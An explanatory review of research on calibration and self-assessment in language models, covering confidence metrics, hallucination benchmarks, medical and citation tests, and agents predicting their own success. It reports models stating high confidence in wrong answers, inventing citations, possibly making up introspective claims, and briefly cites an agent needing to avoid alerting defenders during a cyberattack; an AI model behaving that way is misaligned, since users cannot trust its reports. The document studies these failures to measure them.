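# Overconfidence and limited introspection in neural networks, and what they mean for general intelligence

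## What self-assessment means and how it is measured

In research on neural networks, self-assessment means a network's estimate of its own knowledge, abilities and internal workings. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical connections. Most of the recent evidence on self-assessment concerns large language models ("models" for short), the networks behind chatbots and AI agents.

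In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that both get 90% of questions right. If only one of them gives low confidence on its errors, users of the other can't tell which answers to check. Developers rarely publish measurements of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no such measurement, though they allow that they may have missed isolated cases.

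One argument is that a system that cannot recognize the limits of its knowledge cannot be generally intelligent, because it cannot decide when to learn more, ask for help or stop. Steyvers and Peters (2025) argue more cautiously in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that better metacognition (monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking, and acting on the result) may help AI systems toward general intelligence.

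### How a model produces a probability

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant or agent using example answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward from human raters or automatic checks.

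When someone types a question, the network passes it through many layers of calculation. The intermediate numbers are its activations, also called its internal states. From the last of them the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The software picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so every model produces a kind of confidence even when nobody asks for one.

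Output probability is an awkward measure of a model's confidence. It applies to a string of words rather than a claim, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability of one correct answer. A long answer also gets a tiny probability because the calculation multiplies many numbers below 1. Researchers can correct for length by averaging over the tokens. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter.

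Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The answer, called verbalized confidence, is a number or phrase that the model writes out, such as "I am 80% sure". In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) prompted eleven models to state a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. Written percentages are text, and nothing in the architecture forces them to follow the rules of probability or to agree with the same model's output probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either signal can be accurate while the other is poor. People who chat with a model see only its text, so in practice they have to judge how sure it is from its verbalized confidence, hedges and refusals.

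### Answers, tasks and internal states

Confidence in a given answer is the most studied form of self-assessment. Earlier researchers had trained language models to put their confidence about arithmetic into words. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had models judge their own answers on a wider range of tasks, from trivia to programming. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability that the model assigns to "true" is its confidence, which the researchers called P(True).

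In-advance confidence is a model's confidence, before it attempts a question, that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues measured it as P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They sampled 30 answers from a model to each of many questions, then trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, what fraction were right. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two thirds.

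*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) extends the idea from questions to programming tasks, where an attempt can be long and a failure can have serious consequences. In the paper's example, an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack needs to know beforehand whether a step will work, because a failed step can alert the defenders. Confidence before an attempt is hard to measure because many current models write out hidden reasoning before they reply. On a short task, that reasoning may contain the whole solution, so the estimate no longer precedes the attempt. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for their single-step tasks.

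Reports about internal states must be assessed differently, because no answer key exists for them. A model may write that it was thinking of a particular word, or that it added two numbers by carrying the one, and whether the report is true depends on the model's activations. Since models may simply make up such claims, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests them by altering the activations and observing how the reports change. Researchers call accurate reporting of this kind introspection, though whether the word fits language models is disputed (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*).

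Answers, by contrast, are right or wrong and attempts at tasks succeed or fail, so anyone with a list of outcomes can score the confidence that came with them. For each item, the standard measures need only a confidence between 0 and 1 and a record of whether the answer or attempt succeeded.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example for classifiers, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Formally, for every probability p, a prediction made with confidence p must have probability p of being correct.

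No finite test can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

N is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, and |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. Within that bin, acc is the share of answers that are right and conf is the average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

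ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula takes absolute values. Michael and colleagues therefore also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of right answers. A negative result means underconfidence. Across their question sets, the eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

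Overconfidence and ECE can differ sharply. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on five answers and 30% on another five, and gets three right in each group. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 60%, so its overconfidence is zero, but its confidence in each group is off by 30 points, so its ECE is 0.30. If all ten answers go into one bin, the ECE is also zero. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little, because papers choose bins differently. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Michael and colleagues used ten equal intervals plus an eleventh bin for claims of complete certainty.

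The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model cannot improve its expected score by misreporting its chance of success. If the true chance is p and the model reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The property also makes such rules attractive as rewards in training.

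### Discrimination

Calibration doesn't measure whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which users care about a great deal. This property is called discrimination, and psychologists who study the same ability in people call it metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one carries more confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

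An example with ten questions shows how the measures differ. Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A gives 90% confidence for every answer, and Model B gives 60%. Model C gives 80% for five answers, four of which are right, and 40% for the other five, two of which are right.

| Model | Confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
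| A | 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Model A's calibration error is the gap between its 90% confidence and its 60% accuracy, or 30 percentage points. In its Brier score, each of the six right answers adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the four wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30 and an average of 0.33. The same calculation gives totals of 2.40 for Model B and 2.00 for Model C. Models A and B each have an AUROC of 0.5 because each gives all its answers the same confidence.

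Model C's six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. In 12 of them, the right answer has 80% confidence and the wrong one 40%, so they count as wins. Another 10 pairs tie and count as 5 wins, and in the remaining 2 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. That makes 17 wins out of 24, or about 0.71.

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust or find the four most likely to be wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on ECE alone because a model can look well calibrated by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Model C also has an ECE of zero, but if a user keeps only the answers it gives with 80% confidence, four out of five will be right.

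The Brier score does reflect the difference, because it combines three components, which *EpiCaR* (2026) lists as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty component depends only on the share of right answers, so with six in ten right it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Model A's calibration penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 raises its score to 0.33. Model B has no penalty or deduction, so its score stays at 0.24. Model C's score is reduced by 0.04 for resolution, because the accuracy of each of its two groups of answers differs from the average by 20 points. A Brier score reported alone does not show which component is responsible.

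AUROC measures discrimination but not calibration, the reverse of ECE, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If Model C gave 99% and 90% instead of 80% and 40%, its AUROC would stay at 0.71 while its overconfidence would rise from zero to almost 35 points. This difference also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Steyvers and Peters report that output probabilities consistently beat verbalized confidence, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that verbalized confidence is sometimes better in models that have had instruction tuning, a part of post-training. Both can be right, because the first finding is about discrimination and the second is about calibration.

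### Abstention

The simplest use of a model's confidence is to decide when to abstain, which means declining to answer or to attempt a task, for example by replying "I don't know". Most benchmarks give no points for either that reply or a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose a different rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The model is instructed to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t.

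At a threshold of 0.5, each wrong answer on the ten questions deducts 1 point. Models A and B answer everything and score 6 − 4 = 2. Model C answers only the five questions on which it has 80% confidence and scores 4 − 1 = 3. At a threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer deducts 3 points. Model A still answers everything and scores 6 − 12 = −6, Model B declines all ten questions and scores 0, and Model C answers the same five and scores 4 − 3 = 1. Model B's calibration is therefore enough to decide whether to use the model at a given level of risk, but deciding which of its answers to use requires discrimination.

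### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues used these measures and got encouraging results for 2022. Their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters (adjustable connections), was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters. But both accuracy and calibration fell markedly when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". P(True) was mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated until the prompt included worked examples.

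After training on trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It scored only 0.606 on a story-completion test, but training on that kind of task, among others, raised the figure to 0.853. One result suggests that P(IK) reflects more than a memory of which topics are hard. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the training had never included source material.

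But a good score on any of these measures may not reflect self-knowledge. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, so a predictor that recognizes hard questions would do well without any information about the model itself. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different collections of text, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only the second did. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. Each predictor therefore had some information about its own model, but the gaps of 5 to 7 points are small.

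*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to a single model at different points in its training. Its contrast sets contain questions that one saved version of the model answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. Both versions get identically worded questions, so a question's difficulty cannot explain why one succeeds and the other fails.

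One measure of confidence is the probability that a model gives its own top answer. For the open model Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, this measure reached an AUROC of 0.886 over all questions, close to the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the same model versions being tested. On the contrast sets, the measure scored 0.760 and the estimator 0.825. Even the 0.760 needs careful interpretation, because later versions of a model tend to know more than earlier ones. On contrast sets from another trivia collection, a rule that gave more confidence to the later version, regardless of the question, scored 0.783 for the same model.

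## Overconfidence when answering questions

The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by 9 percentage points on average, but they were badly overconfident on some tests and underconfident on others. The researchers registered their design and planned analyses in advance, which left them less room to pick an analysis after seeing the results. Five of the models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they reply. The other six, including GPT-4o, were chat models.

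The tests included true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading passages from the SAT and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. On the science questions and the reading passages, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. On the reading passages, o3 was right 98% of the time, but its average confidence was 76%.

Most models showed the reverse on the logic puzzles. GPT-4o solved 36% of them with 86% confidence, while o3 solved 97% with 82% confidence. Anyone choosing between the two by confidence alone would have picked the less accurate model. These results cover only the 86 of the original 230 puzzles that all eleven models answered in a usable form.

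In another test, each model received an answer described as its own earlier answer and had to estimate the probability that it was right. Only 52% of these answers were right, because the test included deliberately false ones. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, while o3's was 54%.

### The hard-easy effect

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

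The correct probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a guess k and a margin r, and a person of sex s who has reached age a, it is:

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s),\qquad S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here q is the chance that someone who reaches a given age dies at that age, and S is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. The best possible guess had an average chance of success of 57% over all the questions. A question is harder when the best guess has a lower chance of success.

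With a margin of 1 year, the models gave 34% confidence on average, but their guesses had a 10% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 81% confidence, and their guesses had a 92% chance of being right. So they were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

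This effect can appear even when a model's self-assessment doesn't change. A model that gives 75% confidence for every answer is 35 points overconfident on a test where it scores 40%, and 20 points underconfident on a test where it scores 95%. The pattern only requires confidence to vary less than accuracy, which is also how Michael and colleagues explain it. Average overconfidence therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions, and a 9-point average would shrink or change sign if the researchers added enough easy ones.

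A more informative measure is how closely confidence follows difficulty. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's LifeEval results, with difficulty on one axis and overconfidence on the other. If a model makes near-perfect guesses but always states the same confidence, the slope is about 1, because each extra point of difficulty lowers accuracy by a point without changing confidence. If confidence falls as much as accuracy does, the slope is 0. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence of roughly 80% hardly changed with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

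Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public, and an automated check found strong signs of specific table values in more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that recalls the table can calculate the probability without judging its own knowledge. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one answer, and its slope was still only 0.18 on the 692 answers where the check found no trace of the tables.

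### Whether weaker models show a Dunning-Kruger effect

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that people who lack skill in an area tend to overrate themselves, because they also lack the skill to notice their mistakes. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, argue that models behave similarly. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer.

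| Model | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 19 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 11 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27 points |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72 points |

The least accurate model is by far the most overconfident, as the Dunning-Kruger interpretation predicts. But the two Gemini models and Kimi K2 all gave nearly the same confidence. If each had reported 98% confidence in every answer, their overconfidence would have been 17, 27 and 75 points respectively, close to what Ghosh and Panday measured. This is the hard-easy effect again, except that accuracy is low because the model is weak, not because the questions are hard. Calibration also doesn't improve steadily with accuracy, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was better calibrated than the more accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro.

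The data also have problems. Kimi K2 got 6.6% on HellaSwag, a benchmark with four options per question, where random guessing gets 25%. To score that far below chance, a model would have to recognize many of the right answers and avoid them. More likely, the scoring misread many of Kimi K2's answers, and its 72-point overconfidence may be largely a measurement error. Two of the reported standard deviations in confidence are impossible. For example, Ghosh and Panday report 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but scores from 0 to 100 with an average of 86 can have a standard deviation of at most about 35. They treat that large spread as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the question.

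LifeEval gives a fairer comparison because all eleven models scored between 48% and 55% on it, so differences in accuracy can explain little of the difference in overconfidence. The chat models were still 14 points overconfident on average, while the reasoning models were underconfident by less than 1 point. This is some evidence that less capable models are worse at estimating their own accuracy, but it doesn't show that lack of skill is the cause, because the two groups also differ in training and in how much they write before answering.

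### People and chatbots before and after a task

Students who expect to do well in an exam but then struggle with most of the questions usually lower their predicted score. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots do the same. The researchers ran five studies between late 2023 and March 2025, using the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and its successor Gemini. The last two studies also included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

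In the first two studies, participants predicted American football results and Oscar winners. In the other three, they estimated their scores before and after the main task. In one of these, they had to recognize 20 quick sketches. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions about whether a number was above or below a given value. They had a short practice round with the correct answers, but no feedback during the main round. The researchers repeated the sketch task 30 times and the trivia task 100 times with each chatbot, and compared the averages with those of 164 people on the sketches and 110 on the trivia.

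| Task | Participant | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

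Gemini's result on the sketches is the most extreme. It recognized about one of the 20 sketches, but its estimate of its score rose from 10 before the task to 14 afterward. ChatGPT predicted its score well but afterward overestimated it by more than 3 sketches. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's announcement of the study, Bittel wrote that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations.

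The journal paper's results are more mixed. Claude Haiku's estimates improved after the task in both studies that included it. Claude Sonnet's improved on the trivia questions but got worse in the last study, which used 30 questions about life at an unnamed university. People's estimates improved on the sketches, and in the last study their improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Their estimates didn't improve on the trivia questions, where the average dropped to 9.7, below the score of 11 expected from guessing.

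Averages also make people's predictions look more accurate than they were. Before the trivia round, their mean prediction was almost exactly right, but the typical person was off by 3.5 questions, because some predicted far too many and others far too few. On this measure of individual error, the chatbots did better than people in 13 of 24 comparisons across the five studies, equally well in four and worse in seven.

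People and chatbots picked out their own mistakes better on some tasks than on others. On the sketches, confidence in single answers had an AUROC of 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT. On the trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.50 for people, no better than chance, and only 0.65 for the best chatbot, Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Cash and colleagues suspect that people revise their estimates because they remember how hard the task felt, and that chatbots have no such experience. Their data fit this idea but don't test it directly, and Claude Haiku's results are harder to explain this way. All of the chatbots they tested are now old. Repeated runs of one chatbot also resemble each other far more than different people do, so 100 runs are weaker evidence than 100 participants.

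### Wrong answers and refusals

A model can also show overconfidence by answering when it should have declined. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark that measures this. The benchmark has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than getting the answer wrong.

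Another model then grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two scores matter most here:

$$\text{Net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{Hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its net score is 50 (60 right minus 10 wrong) and its hallucination rate is 25% (10 wrong out of the 40 it didn't get right). The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't get a question right. It is easy to confuse with the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which here is 10 out of 70, or 14%.

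In the AA-Omniscience benchmark, a wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it, as in the rule of Kalai and colleagues at a threshold of 0.5. Only three of the 36 models tested in November 2025 scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Artificial Analysis's launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), described all the other models as more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The difficulty matters because Jackson and colleagues had tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard.

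Scores have since improved a great deal. In April 2026, the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed was 57%, up from 39% at launch, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. In October the firm replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so comparing its scores directly with those from 2025 understates the progress. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 by the start of November 2026.

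The published figures can be used to estimate how often some of these models answered correctly, answered incorrectly or did neither. The first three models in the table took the 2025 test and the last two took version 1.1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% | 56 |
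| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% | 58 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% | 7 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of 2025, less than a third of GPT-5's, because it left most questions unanswered. When the two models gave a full answer, they were wrong about equally often. Among the newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also answers more than a fifth of them incorrectly, so Gemini 4 Carbon has the higher net score.

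Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it is no higher than 46. The model must therefore have got fewer than half the questions right and only a few percent wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. This is a large advance on models that guessed at nearly everything. But the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the declined questions Gemini 4 Argon would have got right if it had tried, so its low hallucination rate could reflect a good deal of underconfidence.

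### Medical questions

In medicine, a confident error can do more harm than a refusal. *RadLE 2.0*, a 2026 test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, contains 200 radiology cases and requires a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if correct and loses as many if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

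A panel of radiologists scored 989 of 2,000 possible points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone the gap was much smaller, and the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, came close to the radiologists. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and models built for medicine were the worst at declining. They attempted almost every case and were often wrong at medium or high confidence.

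The lab's first version of the test measured accuracy differently. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported scores on that version of 51% for the best model, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Diagnostic skill has therefore improved quickly, and much of the remaining gap between the models and the radiologists in the second version comes from how they handle their errors.

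A model's high confidence score can be weak evidence that its answer is right. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), GPT-4o answered 237 exam questions and got 71 wrong. It gave a confidence score of 8 or higher to 67 of the wrong answers and 165 of the 166 right ones. The difference is statistically significant, but discarding every answer with a score below 8 would have removed only 4 of the 71 errors and raised the share of right answers from 70% to 71%.

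### Conversations with citations

Most of these tests use single questions with short answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations, which are closer to ordinary use. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three rounds, with another model playing the user and asking the follow-up questions. The tested model must support its factual claims with citations.

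Outside programming, an automated judge splits each reply into individual claims, finds the cited sources and reads them in full. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For programming, it marks the whole reply as a hallucination if the code relies on a package or function that doesn't exist.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, the rates were 54% and 38%. These rates are shares of all checked claims or replies, unlike the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. Search mainly reduced the number of invented sources. On the research questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7%, but 30% of its claims still included something that the cited source did not support.

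A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so these percentages don't mean that 30% of the claims were false. They also don't measure stated confidence. The judge is imperfect too. In a check of a little over 120 claims, it agreed with human readers on 88% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two human readers agreed with each other on 93%. Still, readers of such a reply see a definite statement with a source attached, and nothing marks the claims that the source doesn't support.

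Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, and on tasks that required citations, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier mistakes, which stay in the text it reads before each new reply. On programming tasks the rate fell, probably because later questions were narrower.

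In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented than when it was obscure. They suggest this is because an obscure title leaves just enough trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one leaves no consistent trace. GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often in its reasoning mode, especially on the obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

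## Overconfidence when predicting success on long tasks

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. It uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. A long task can take hours, and a failed attempt can leave damage, such as broken code. An agent therefore needs to estimate its chance of success before it starts, to decide whether the task is worth attempting, and again during the work, to decide whether to continue, ask a person for help, or stop.

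The right decision depends on what success and failure are worth. If success gains G, failure costs L and declining costs nothing, an attempt with a probability p of success is worth this much on average:

$$p\,G-(1-p)\,L$$

Attempting a task has a positive expected value when the probability of success, p, is above L/(G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the agent should attempt only tasks with a better than 50% chance of success. If a failure loses nine times as much, the agent needs a better than 90% chance. An overconfident agent overestimates p, so it attempts some tasks whose actual chance of success is below the threshold.

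### Predictions before short coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues first tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in a single attempt, and warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. In a separate prompt, they asked it to write the code.

Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5, so they were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better, although most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so greater general ability didn't reliably improve predictions.

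### Nine work contracts

In the next experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. A contract paid one dollar for correct code and charged one dollar for incorrect code, so overconfidence could lose the model money. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code worked. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

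The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. They built 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so on average half of the contracts were solvable.

A contract with success probability p is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so accepting it pays only if p is above 50%. Suppose a model can solve half of nine contracts on average but estimates an 80% chance of success on each. By that estimate, each contract is worth 60 cents, or 5.40 dollars for all nine, so the model accepts them all. It succeeds half the time and earns nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the solvable half and earn 4.50 dollars.

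Calibration alone would not make the model profitable, because it also has to accept solvable contracts more often than unsolvable ones. If it accepts 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns on average 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20 dollars per offer, or 1.80 dollars over nine offers.

GPT-4.1 behaved much like the overconfident model in this example. Its confidence and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of its offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve. It could already tell some solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but this added little to its profits until it began to decline more offers.

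The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above 50%. The models had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

### Reasonable decisions from inflated estimates

A model could lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it ignores them. To distinguish these causes, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off in each model's estimated chance of success, above which it accepted and below which it declined. They let the cut-off vary with the model's earnings so far. These cut-offs reproduced most of each model's decisions.

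A rational decision-maker whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off has no preference between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value that the model places on having earned w dollars, then at the cut-off p_T:

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one after another. For every model, more money always had a higher value, as rational choice requires. The models were also risk-averse, which means losing a dollar affected their decisions more than gaining one. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, for example, the cut-off rises from 50% to two thirds.

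Risk aversion explains how a small change in confidence could change behavior so much. A model with a cut-off of two thirds accepts a contract when it estimates a 70% chance of success and declines it at 60%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and the inflated estimates were the main reason they earned so little.

The agreement between estimates and decisions is also some evidence that the stated numbers are meaningful. But the model wrote both in the same reply, with the estimate first, so it may have simply chosen a decision that matched the number. The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. The original models had either all solved or all failed each task, so a model could do well just by recognizing hard tasks.

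### Estimates after every step

As an agent works on a longer task, it gets new evidence, such as error messages and test results, that should improve its estimates of whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that require changing existing code. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call it estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the problem.

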